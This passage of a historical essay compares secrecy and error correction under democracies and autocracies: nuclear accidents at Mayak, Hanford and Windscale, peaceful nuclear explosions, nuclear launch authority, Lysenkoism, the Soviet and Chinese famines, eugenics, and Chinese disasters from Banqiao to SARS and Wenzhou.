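The Green Run remained secret for almost four decades, according to GAO. In 1986, public pressure led the government to release thousands of pages of Hanford records. The reporter Karen Dorn Steele and a citizens' group in Spokane found the radioactive releases in those records, according to Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies*. The Soviet government began to disclose Mayak's history in 1989, so the two countries kept these secrets for about equally long.

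Mayak did more harm than Hanford, however, and this is the main objection to Brown's comparison. From 1949 to 1956, Mayak released about 2.75 million curies of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank. About 28,000 people lived along its banks, and the authorities eventually moved about 7,500 of them. Later studies found more leukaemia and other cancers among residents with higher doses. Hanford stored its most radioactive waste in tanks, some of which later leaked into the ground, and discharged its cooling water into the Columbia, one of the largest rivers in North America.

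A total in curies does not show such differences. A short-lived isotope in a huge river is much less dangerous than a long-lived one in a village's drinking water. Iodine-131 was a tiny fraction of Brown's 200 million curies, but it accounted for more than 90 percent of the historical dose at Hanford, according to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*. A large federal study published in 2002 found no link between estimated doses of Hanford iodine and thyroid disease. After forty years of secrecy, some local people understandably do not believe that finding.

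The gap was even wider for workers. In Mayak's worst years, the average worker in its plutonium separation plant received about one sievert a year, many times what the average Hanford worker received in a career. Secrecy can explain why neither government warned its citizens, but not why Mayak was so much dirtier. Dictatorship may have contributed, since Stalin wanted a bomb quickly and Mayak's managers had good reason to fear him. But the Soviet Union was also much poorer, had just lost some 27 million people in the Second World War, and was trying to catch up with a country that already had the bomb.

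### The accidents of autumn 1957

On 29 September 1957, a waste tank at Mayak exploded after its cooling system failed. The disaster is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because Mayak's own town was not on any public map. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity, a tenth of which drifted away in a cloud that contaminated land up to 300 km to the north-east. Officials moved about 1,000 people from the nearest villages within about ten days, and roughly another 10,000 over the next two years without telling them the real reason. A regional newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights.

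Less than two weeks later, on 10 October, staff at Windscale in north-west England discovered a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. They put the fire out with water the next day. Officials soon found radioactive iodine in local milk. According to EBSCO, they first impounded milk from within 3 km of the plant, then extended the ban to about 500 square kilometres. They brought in clean milk and lifted the ban after a few weeks. The ban gave children near Windscale protection that many families around Chernobyl lacked 29 years later.

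The British government hid the cause of the Windscale fire. A committee under Sir William Penney, a leading bomb scientist, interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October, according to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, which reproduces its findings. The government published its own account on 8 November but kept Penney's report secret until January 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times article *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan ordered a rewrite, told his Cabinet that publishing the original would not be in the public interest, and had the circulating copies recalled.

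IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* explains that Macmillan was negotiating with the United States to resume nuclear cooperation, and that the report clearly identified the failings behind the Windscale accident. Britain shared information from the inquiry with American atomic officials but withheld it from the British public. The published account mainly blamed the operating staff, much as Soviet officials did after Chernobyl.

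Some information still reached the public through scientists. The fire had released polonium-210, a highly toxic substance, and the Atomic Energy Authority's own staff mentioned this in two papers in 1958, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. One was in the journal *Nature*, which few farmers are likely to have read. Many people in the 1980s still thought the government had concealed the release. *Windscale fire* estimates that the accident caused about 190 cancers, around 100 of them fatal, but more recent studies suggest fewer.

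The Soviet government did not acknowledge the Kyshtym explosion until 1989. The dissident biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a British magazine in 1976, and the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA had known about an accident at the plant since around 1960 but had told nobody outside the government. It released its files only in 1977, after a Freedom of Information Act request. Many people suspect that American officials kept quiet to protect their own nuclear industry, though this is hard to prove.

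Both governments therefore hid important information for more than thirty years. But the Soviet government hid the accident itself from the people in its path, while the British government told people about the danger and hid what had caused it. Hiding an accident kills people immediately, and hiding its causes makes another one more likely, although Britain shut down both Windscale reactors for good.

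### Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes

Both superpowers also tried to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The American programme, Plowshare, was much more public than Hanford, so it helps to separate the effect of secrecy from that of democracy. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. The designs of the explosives were secret, but the AEC announced the yields of most tests in advance. Foreign visitors and reporters attended the first test, in New Mexico, and saw radioactive gas escape from the shaft.

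The best account of the Soviet programme is Milo Nordyke's *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (1998). Nordyke had worked at Livermore, the laboratory that ran Plowshare, and is fairly sympathetic to the technology. He counts 122 Soviet explosions, excluding tests to develop special explosives. The American figure of 27 includes such tests, and removing them makes the difference in scale even greater.

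| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Years of explosions | 1961–73 | 1965–88 |
| Explosions, without tests to develop explosives | 12 | 122 |
| Locations away from weapons test sites | 4 | more than 100 |
| Applications in industrial use | 0 | 5 |

Project Chariot, the most famous Plowshare plan, would have used nuclear explosions to dig a harbour in north-west Alaska. The AEC described the site as far from any human habitation, but the Inupiat village of Point Hope was about 50 km away and its people hunted caribou there. The villagers formed a council and wrote to the AEC to object (Pell 2023, *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?*). Biologists had pressed for environmental studies, which showed that radioactivity passed from lichen to caribou and then to the people who ate them.

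The AEC dropped the project in August 1962. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Chariot, Alaska, Site* attributes this to strong public opposition. Two of the biologists lost their university jobs for speaking out. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Look before detonating nukes* acknowledges that the university declined to keep Les Viereck on its staff after he resigned from the research in protest, and dismissed William Pruitt after he criticised the plan in public. The university gave both men honorary doctorates in 1993.

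The agency that gave up its publicly known plan for the Chariot site also ran a secret experiment there. In 1962, government scientists spread soil containing fallout from Nevada on plots at the site to see how radioactivity moved in Arctic conditions. They then buried about 15,000 pounds of contaminated soil without a fence or a warning sign. Villagers learned of it only 30 years later, when the historian Dan O'Neill obtained the documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Burial of A-Waste in Alaska in ’62 Disclosed* (1992).

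Plowshare failed for commercial reasons as well as because of public opposition. The programme's last hope was to release natural gas from dense rock, but the gas came out slightly radioactive and the companies could not sell it. By 1974 the government and its partners had spent about $82 million on this, and expected to recover at most 40 percent from 25 years of production. The Department of Energy dates the end of the programme to 1975, and Nordyke to 1977.

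Soviet officials did not have to persuade the public. Nordyke writes that they seldom told local people about the explosions, even when one took place near their homes. The first, at Chagan in Kazakhstan in 1965, created a reservoir, and the minister in charge of the nuclear programme was reportedly the first person to swim in the crater. The explosion released about 20 percent of its radioactivity into the air. American and Japanese instruments detected some of it over Japan, an apparent violation of the 1963 test ban. The Soviet government replied that the leak was too small to have crossed its borders.

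Most of the later explosions were deep underground and released nothing at the time. By Nordyke's count, five of these deep explosions leaked promptly, and gas escaped at 26 sites in all, mostly when workers drilled back into the cavities. The worst case was in Siberia in 1978, when melting permafrost broke the seal on a shaft and the wind carried radioactivity 150 km over uninhabited land. A 1972 explosion in a mine on the Kola Peninsula exposed the city of Kirovsk to about a tenth of a normal year's background radiation. Nordyke relies heavily on figures from the Russian atomic ministry, which had an interest in keeping them low, so they are best read as minimums.

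The largest American and Soviet schemes ended at about the same time. American planners considered blasting a new canal across Central America, which could have required evacuating up to 30,000 people, but a presidential commission advised against relying on the idea in 1970. Soviet planners wanted to use several hundred nuclear explosives to divert water from the Pechora, a northern river, towards the Caspian Sea. The government withdrew its support for the plan in the early 1970s, partly because of concern about the effects on the Arctic Ocean and partly because a 1971 trial showed that the ground was unsuitable. Soviet scientists and officials could therefore stop a bad project without elections or a free press.

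They could not easily end the Soviet programme as a whole. Its last explosion was in September 1988, and it closed because Mikhail Gorbachev applied his 1989 moratorium on weapons tests to peaceful explosions too. By then Plowshare, the American programme, had been over for more than a decade. Comparing Plowshare with Hanford suggests that openness made American officials more careful. The comparison with the Soviet programme suggests that a free public was one reason Plowshare stayed small. Neither comparison is perfect, because American companies, unlike Soviet ministries, had to make a profit.

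### Who could start a nuclear war

The decision to use nuclear weapons is almost as concentrated in the United States as it was in the Soviet Union. An American president can order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress, the courts or the defense secretary. Pentagon staff check that the order comes from the president, but not whether it is wise. The Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training to launch missiles, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

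One person has this power so that an order can be given quickly, since missiles could arrive within about half an hour. But this means nobody can veto a mistaken order. The Soviet system may have formally involved more people. From the mid-1980s, the party leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase for authorising a launch, and the order had to go through the General Staff. Nobody knows how freely the minister and the general staff chief could have objected in a crisis.

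Both governments also worried that an attack would kill the leader before he could respond. President Eisenhower secretly allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him. Stafford and colleagues point out that he knew this increased the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". The public learned the details only in the 1990s. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the General Staff, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire. The designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it.

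Perimeter had a sensible purpose, because a leader who was confident of retaliation even after his own death would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret from the Americans, so it could not deter them. Eisenhower's policy was secret too. Citizens of both countries thought that the power to start a nuclear war rested with their leader, when each government had spread that power among more people.

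During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at an American base in Montana rewired their equipment so that they could launch missiles without permission. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that someone later altered the evidence to mislead investigators. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he argues that the American military often failed to learn from such incidents because its units had reasons to hide them. Engineers and officers in a democracy can hide failures just as a dictator's frightened subordinates do, if their careers depend on a clean record and no outsider can check it.

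In the same crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine being harassed by American warships reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it, although witnesses disagree about how close they came to firing. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. The American warning system had also produced false alarms, in 1979 because of a training tape and in 1980 because of a faulty computer chip.

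These stories do not show which side was safer, because Sagan and the journalist Eric Schlosser could use American archives and the Freedom of Information Act, while most Soviet near misses are known only from the memories of a few officers. The absence of a nuclear war is not strong evidence of safety either. If the chance of an accidental war had been 1 percent a year, the world would still have had about a two in three chance of avoiding one for forty years.

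Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) gives the fullest account of accidents with American weapons. In January 1961, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. The Pentagon officially listed 32 serious accidents, but Schlosser obtained a document recording at least 700 significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968.

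He also describes how Bob Peurifoy, an engineer at a weapons laboratory, spent years urging the military to fit better safety devices. Peurifoy was particularly worried about a missile carried by bombers that were kept ready for take-off, because a fire on the runway might have set off its warhead. From the 1970s he raised the problem inside the secret system, with little success. In 1990 the heads of the weapons laboratories told Congress about the danger, newspapers reported it, and within weeks the defense secretary had the missiles removed from those bombers.

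## What did Lysenkoism and the famines show about correcting scientific error?

Bob Peurifoy kept his job while he campaigned for safer nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet state shot or imprisoned many of the people who tried to correct Lysenkoism. Lysenkoism dominated Soviet agricultural science for about thirty years after specialists had publicly urged caution. The famines had much larger causes than Lysenkoism, although some writers blame it for millions of deaths.

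### What Lysenko claimed

Trofim Lysenko was an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family who became known in the late 1920s for a technique he called vernalisation. Winter wheat needs a cold spell before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn, but a severe frost can kill it. Lysenko chilled damp seeds and sowed them in spring instead. Chilling does let spring-sown winter wheat flower, and botanists in Russia, Germany and the United States had already studied this without finding that it raised yields. Lysenko said it would raise them greatly. He also believed that chilling changed a plant's heredity, so that winter wheat could permanently become spring wheat. By the mid-1930s he and his chief ideologist, Isaak Prezent, denied that genes existed.

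Geneticists already knew that Lysenko was wrong about heredity. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts that several leading plant scientists wrote in a farming newspaper in November 1929 that vernalisation was promising but needed comprehensive testing before wide use. The government still ordered farms to adopt it in 1931. Joseph Stalin had badly damaged agriculture by forcing peasants into collective farms, and officials wanted quick results. Lysenko promised new crop varieties in two or three years, rather than the four or five that geneticists promised.

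Biologists have since found that organisms can sometimes pass on changes in how their genes work. The historian Loren Graham concluded in *Lysenko's Ghost* (2016) that this research does not vindicate Lysenko.

Lysenko also rejected statistics, which made his mistakes hard to detect. Suppose a treatment lowers yields by 5 percent, while the weather makes them vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss *δ* when the standard deviation is *σ*, a researcher needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*²/*δ*² observations with the treatment and as many without it. A farm that compared its harvests before and after adopting the treatment would need about 250 years of each. If it sowed treated and untreated plots side by side, the weather would affect both equally. If the remaining standard deviation were 5 percent, 16 plots of each would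 be enough.

### How the party settled the argument

Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet Union's leading plant scientist, had collected seeds in about 50 countries and was the first president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. At first he helped Lysenko. According to *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017), Vavilov praised vernalisation at an international congress in 1932 because it could make plants from different regions flower at the same time, which would let breeders cross them. The geneticist and historian Valery Soyfer has criticised Vavilov for promoting Lysenko in those years.

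By 1935 vernalisation had proved too laborious to be practical, and it stopped some seeds from germinating. Lysenko blamed these failures on enemies, which appealed to Stalin. Geneticists debated Lysenko at the academy in 1936 and before a panel of party philosophers in 1939, but neither debate settled the dispute. Between the two debates, the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members during the Great Purge, Stalin's campaign of mass arrests and executions. Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938, and the next year he and Prezent complained to the prime minister that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in January 1943.

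Geneticists challenged Lysenko again after the Second World War. Biologists sent the party's Central Committee many complaints about him, and British and American geneticists published detailed criticism at their Soviet colleagues' request. But the Cold War soon made foreign support dangerous. In October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin asking for protection, and Stalin replied within four days that the party would back him.

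Lysenko opened a special session of the academy on 31 July 1948 with a speech that Stalin had reviewed. Only eight of the 56 other speakers defended genetics. In his closing statement, Lysenko revealed that the Central Committee had approved his speech, and three of the eight recanted at once. Of the eight, only Joseph Rapoport, who had described how chemicals could speed up plant breeding by causing mutations, never recanted.

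Stalin's decision to side with Lysenko in 1948 is a better example of Sah's warning about depending on one person's judgement than of the dictator's dilemma. Fear had certainly silenced many scientists, but the dilemma does not explain his decision, because geneticists had made their case in letters, journals and public debates.

The retreat from Lysenkoism began in 1952, the year before Stalin died, when he allowed a botanical journal to publish an article criticising Lysenko's views on species. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leading nuclear physicists, signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's dominance, and the authorities removed him as the academy's president. But he had already won over Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, by promising much larger harvests, and he stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. In June 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against one of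 Lysenko's allies who was standing for full membership of the separate Academy of Sciences, and its members rejected the candidate in a secret ballot. Genetics could recover fully only after the party leadership removed Khrushchev that October. Lysenko lost control of the Institute of Genetics in 1965, and Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair*, counts thirty years of dominance up to that date.

### Three kinds of damage

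Soviet biology suffered most. Borinskaya and colleagues count at least 10 leading researchers at Vavilov's plant institute alone who were shot or died in prison, and 12 more who survived years of prison or exile. In all of Nazi Germany, the authorities murdered two biologists and dismissed 39 for political or racial reasons. After the 1948 session, several thousand Soviet scientists and teachers lost their jobs or their rank. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains, and no new Soviet genetics textbook appeared until 1963. According to Young's *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (1978), generations of medical students learned no genetics. The Soviet lag in genetics later helped Yuri Ovchinnikov argue for a larger biological weapons programme.

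The damage to harvests is less clear. Young summarises work by the biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, who found no sign that Lysenkoism had reduced Soviet wheat yields. Lysenko also denied that plants of the same species compete with one another, so he had farmers sow trees in tight clumps as windbreaks, a method called cluster planting. Most of the trees died, and Lewontin and Levins cite an estimate that the method wasted a billion roubles.

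Wheat yields may have avoided a decline because breeders quietly ignored Lysenko. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, used genetics to develop a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but told the 1948 session that he had followed Lysenko's school. His concealment protected correct methods from an ignorant government. Even where yields did not fall, they might have risen without Lysenko's influence. American farmers greatly increased their maize harvests from the 1930s by planting crosses between inbred lines. Lysenko opposed inbreeding, and the Soviet Union did not widely adopt such hybrids until the 1950s.

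Lysenko's methods cannot explain the Soviet famines. The famine of 1932–33 killed about 6 million people, mainly because of collectivisation, state grain seizures and poor harvests. Vernalised seed then covered only a tiny share of the country's grain land. The famine of 1946–47, which killed up to 2 million, followed a drought and a devastating war, and the state again took too much grain. The famines helped Lysenko more than he contributed to them, because officials were desperate for a miracle and Stalin wanted someone to blame. Lysenko was most powerful between 1948 and 1964, when the Soviet Union had no mass famine.

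### China's Great Leap Forward

Lysenko's ideas spread to China, which had a much worse famine. In 1958 Mao Zedong, the Communist Party leader, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise very quickly. He also issued eight instructions for farming, including close planting and deep ploughing. Close planting relied on Lysenko's belief that plants of the same species do not compete, and deep ploughing copied a method Lysenko had supported. The journalist Jasper Becker reported in *Hungry Ghosts* (1996) that officials in southern China ordered peasants to plant rice at four to five times the usual density in 1958, and at about twice that the next year. Crowded seedlings died for lack of light and nutrients, and very deep ploughing buried fertile topsoil.

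Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much these methods reduced the grain harvest. They were probably a minor cause of the fall in output, because the Great Leap also moved 41 million workers off the land, about a fifth of the farm labour force. The area sown with grain shrank from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. China had officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956, so Lysenko's farming methods were spreading there even though his theory had lost its monopoly.

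Poor harvests alone cannot explain the famine of 1959–61, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculated how much food remained in the countryside after the state had taken its share. In the 19 provinces they studied, the 1959 harvest left rural people with about 2,329 calories a day on average. They estimated that an average person, counting children and the elderly, needed 804 to avoid starvation and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. Some places must therefore have had far less than others.

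The researchers then compared death rates with each province's capacity to grow grain. They estimated that capacity from weather, land and population because officials had falsified the harvest figures. In the famine years only, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person.

Meng and colleagues blame a rigid quota system. The state set each region's quota in advance, using harvest figures that were usually at least two years old, and collected it even if the crop failed. Their example has two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons of grain to survive. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five.

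| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed transfer | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

When both regions' harvests fall by a fifth, the total of 336 tons is still enough to feed everyone. But region A grows more grain than region B, so it loses more, and people there starve because its quota does not change. The researchers roughly estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. Other causes account for the rest, and the data are too coarse to capture differences within provinces.

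Local officials often lied about harvests, and fixing quotas without regard to their current reports was a way to give them less reason to lie. This was one answer to the dictator's dilemma, but it also meant that true reports of hunger did not change the quotas.

False reports still did great harm. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), lists 22 provinces that overstated their 1958 harvests, by between 13 percent (Jilin) and 308 percent (Shandong). One commune claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare, the same impossible yield that Lysenko had promised Stalin. Mao began to worry about having too much grain and proposed sowing less land. China's net grain exports reached a record 4.16 million tons in 1959.

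Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain to find out who knew about the famine. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry peasants. By 1959 provincial officials were selling back more where the famine was worse. The central government began to favour those provinces only in 1961, after about 15 million people had died. The researchers conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government did not. But the same pattern would appear if the leaders in Beijing had heard about the famine and refused to believe it. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the possibility of famine with them in July 1959, and Mao dismissed him.

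Local officials also had careers to protect. Kung and Chen's *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011) studied how this affected grain collection and deaths, but the journal's editors have since warned that possible errors make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable (American Political Science Review, 2023). The paper compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. It reported that alternates took about 3 percent more excess grain and that political rank explained 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

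Two other studies support parts of the argument. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, looked only at officials ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership, and found a gap in grain procurement three times as large as the average gap between the two groups. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China’s Great Famine*, compared counties that the government gave different yield targets based on their location, and found that higher targets led to excessive procurement and then to famine. So ambition and fear probably both contributed, though nobody has a reliable figure for the share of deaths they caused.

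Lysenkoism and the Great Leap famine are mainly evidence about error correction, because most of the harm came from persisting after the methods had failed and from punishing people who pointed this out. Stalin and Mao took some reckless decisions, such as ordering vernalisation before anyone had tested it properly. But they expected larger harvests and do not seem to have knowingly accepted a high chance of disaster, so neither case is strong evidence that dictators like risk more than elected leaders do.

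### Do democracies have famines?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a famine. His reasons, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), were that newspapers tell the government that people are starving and elections give it a reason to act. A government can usually afford to act, because a famine rarely affects more than 5 or 10 percent of the population and it can give those people paid work so that they can buy food. Mao told party officials in 1962 that without democracy leaders would not know what was happening below them. Sen observed that Mao's point was only about information, and that well-informed rulers may still not care.

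India is Sen's main example. In the 1950s it was about as poor as China, but it has had no famine on the Chinese scale since independence in 1947. When drought struck the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government employed millions of people on public works.

Sen's critics have offered several counterexamples. About a million people died in Ireland in the 1840s, when Britain had a parliament and a free press, and 2 or 3 million died in Bengal under British rule a century later. Sen replies that the victims could not vote out the government responsible. In Sudan, perhaps 250,000 people died in 1988 under an elected prime minister, Sadiq al-Mahdi. But most of the victims lived in the southern war zone, where much of the population had been unable to vote. Militias allied with the government had driven many of the victims from their homes. Hunger also killed people under elected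 governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders reply that these were weak new democracies and that far fewer people died. Estimates of the deaths in Malawi range from a few hundred to a few thousand.

If every democracy that has a famine counts as not functioning, Sen's claim becomes true by definition. The more modest claim that elected governments rarely let very large numbers of their own voters starve is easier to defend. Elections did much less to reduce chronic malnutrition, which seldom makes headlines as famine does. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as the whole Chinese famine caused.

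### Why Stalin spared physics

Soviet ideologists also planned a meeting in 1949 to condemn quantum mechanics and relativity. It never took place, which Borinskaya and colleagues attribute to the military importance of nuclear research. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway repeats a second-hand story in which the head of the bomb project warned that rejecting these theories would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin supposedly agreed to leave the physicists in peace because "we can always shoot them later". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

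Autocrats can protect true science when failure would be visible and would harm them. Stalin badly wanted a bomb, and a test would show immediately whether it worked. A bad farming method fails slowly in distant fields, its inventor can blame the weather or saboteurs, and the people who go hungry don't decide whether to keep it.

Individual physicists were not safe. During the Great Purge, the secret police imprisoned Lev Landau, a future Nobel laureate, for a year and shot several of his colleagues. But physicists later used their influence to help biologists. They signed the 1955 letter against Lysenko, and from 1956 physics institutes gave geneticists their own laboratories.

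### Eugenics in the democracies

Democracies also wrote bad genetics into law through eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and more than 30 American states eventually had one. Surgeons sterilised over 60,000 people under these laws. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law 8–1 in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. Carrie Buck, whom the state called feeble-minded, had progressed normally at school, and her lawyer was a friend of the people who wanted to sterilise her. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, many of them under pressure.

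Scientists could have seen early on that sterilisation would do little. Suppose a condition appears only in people with two copies of a gene variant, and that this variant makes up a share *q* of all copies of the gene in the population. The condition then affects *q*² of people. Sterilising all of them reduces *q* to *q*/(1 + *q*) in the next generation, because healthy carriers of a single copy still have children. A condition that affects 1 person in 100 would take about 22 generations to fall to 1 in 1,000. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published this result in 1917. The true prospects were even worse, because "feeble-mindedness" was a vague label with no single genetic cause.

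Opponents of eugenics could speak freely, and sometimes they won. The British Parliament rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931, and Catholics helped to defeat similar laws elsewhere. But when the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising criminals in 1942, it left *Buck v. Bell* in place. Most American states did not repeal their sterilisation laws or stop using them until the 1960s and 1970s. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilised two Black sisters aged 12 and 14. Their family sued the government, and the case led to much stricter federal rules on consent.

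Compulsory sterilisation lasted more than 60 years in the United States, about twice as long as Lysenkoism in the Soviet Union. Most of the victims were poor, and many lived in institutions, so elected politicians had little to fear from them. Autocracies had both the worst and some of the better records, much as Sah's theory would predict. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people in little more than a decade, while the Soviet Union banned eugenics in 1930. Lysenko's supporters then used the link between eugenics and genetics to attack both.

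American eugenics and Lysenkoism differed most in what happened to their critics. American geneticists who attacked eugenics kept their laboratories and went on teaching, so the knowledge needed to correct the law was always available. The Soviet Union had to rebuild genetics while Lysenko's supporters still ran many of its agricultural schools. Pavel Lobanov, who chaired the 1948 session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

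## Did China repeat the Soviet pattern of hiding disasters?

China hastily built thousands of dams during the Great Leap Forward. Sixty-two dams in Henan province failed during one storm in August 1975. The collapse of the largest, Banqiao, was probably the deadliest dam failure in history. The government hid it from most of the public for about thirty years, almost as long as the Soviet government hid the Kyshtym explosion. News of later Chinese disasters came out much sooner.

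| Disaster | Deaths | First public news | Fuller official account | Who held information back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banqiao dam, August 1975 | 26,000 to 230,000 | about 10 years, in specialist books | 30 years | National leaders |
| SARS, November 2002 | 774 worldwide | 3 months | 5 months | Guangdong province, then the health ministry |
| Wenzhou train crash, July 2011 | 40 | minutes | 5 months | Railway ministry and national censors |
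| Tianjin explosions, August 2015 | 173 | minutes | 6 months | The company beforehand, censors afterwards |
| COVID-19, December 2019 | millions worldwide | about 3 weeks | about 6 weeks, for spread between people | Wuhan officials and the national health commission |

### Banqiao and two dams in democracies

Human Rights Watch's *The Three Gorges Dam in China* gives the most detailed account of Banqiao in English, drawing on an unpublished investigation by a Chinese journalist. The dam dated from the early 1950s, and its builders meant it to survive a flood expected once in 1,000 years. During the Great Leap Forward, officials added more than 100 dams in the region and neglected the channels that carried floodwater away. Chen Xing, a leading water engineer, warned that if a dam broke, the water would have nowhere to go. He had designed a nearby reservoir with twelve sluice gates, but an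 official called this too conservative and cut the number to five. The party then purged Chen for his criticism. At Banqiao, officials stored 32 million cubic metres more water than the design safely allowed.

The storm of August 1975 was worse than the one the Banqiao dam's builders had planned for, and silt partly blocked the gates. The evening before the dam broke, a local committee met to discuss which dams were in danger, but it did not discuss Banqiao, which people called the "iron dam". The dam broke early on 8 August. In Shahedian, just below it, officials had ordered an evacuation, and 827 of about 6,000 people died. In the next commune, which had no warning, about half of the 36,000 people died.

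China's leaders learned of the disaster quickly. A vice-premier flew over the flood on 12 August with Chen, who had by then returned to favour. Two days later, on Chen's advice, the leadership had several surviving dams blown up to drain the water. But the official press never mentioned the collapse. In 1989 the water ministry gave a toll of 85,600 in a book with a print run of 1,500. In 1992 it called that figure an error and replaced it with 26,000. Eight senior critics of the planned Three Gorges dam had put the toll at 230,000, and The Economic Observer's *The Forgotten Legacy of the Banqiao Dam Collapse* puts it at 171,000. The higher estimates include people who died of hunger and disease in the following weeks. According to The World of Chinese's *Dam in Distress* (2019), the subject became suitable for discussion only after another thirty years.

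Democracies have ignored similar warnings. On 9 October 1963, a mountainside slid into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in northern Italy and pushed a wave over the dam, killing about 1,900 people. The power company had watched the slope move for three years and thought it could control the danger by adjusting the water level. The journalist Tina Merlin had warned of a landslide in 1959. Prosecutors charged her with spreading false news, but a court acquitted her. In 1979 the Machhu II dam in Gujarat, India, failed in a flood that its spillway was too small to handle. Estimates of the death toll range from 1,800 to 25,000. *No One Had a Tongue to Speak* (2011), by Utpal Sandesara and Tom Wooten, describes how the state government closed its own judicial inquiry before it finished.

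So democracies also took the kind of risks that China took at Banqiao, and India never established a reliable death toll either. But Italians and Indians learned of their disasters almost at once. An Italian court eventually sent one engineer to prison, though he served a small part of his sentence. The Chinese water minister accepted responsibility at a conference on dam safety, but she kept her post for years and later championed the Three Gorges dam.

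### SARS

SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, first appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. In January, provincial experts described it in a report that officials marked top secret. Under Chinese rules, an infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a local official who warned the public would have broken the law. Guangdong published its first figures on 11 February 2003. Ten days later, an infected doctor from the province checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

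The national government then hid the outbreak in the capital. In early April the health minister reported 12 cases in Beijing. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to two broadcasters that one military hospital had 60. Neither used his letter, but *Time* magazine did. On 20 April the leadership dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official count rose about ninefold overnight. After that, quarantine and contact tracing worked well, and the World Health Organization declared the outbreak contained in July.

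SARS therefore involved both kinds of suppression. Guangdong's officials kept quiet partly because national rules required it, and the ministry misled the public about the outbreak in Beijing though it had every means to find out the truth. The leaders corrected this quickly once they decided to, but only pressure from a surgeon and a foreign magazine brought them to that decision.

### Wenzhou and Tianjin

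By 2011, hundreds of millions of Chinese people were using social media, so nobody could hide a large accident in a city. On 23 July, a high-speed train ran into another that had stopped on a viaduct near Wenzhou. Passengers posted pleas for help within minutes. When railway workers buried part of the wreckage the next day, public outcry forced them to dig it up again. Newspapers investigated freely for almost a week before the propaganda authorities told them to stop.

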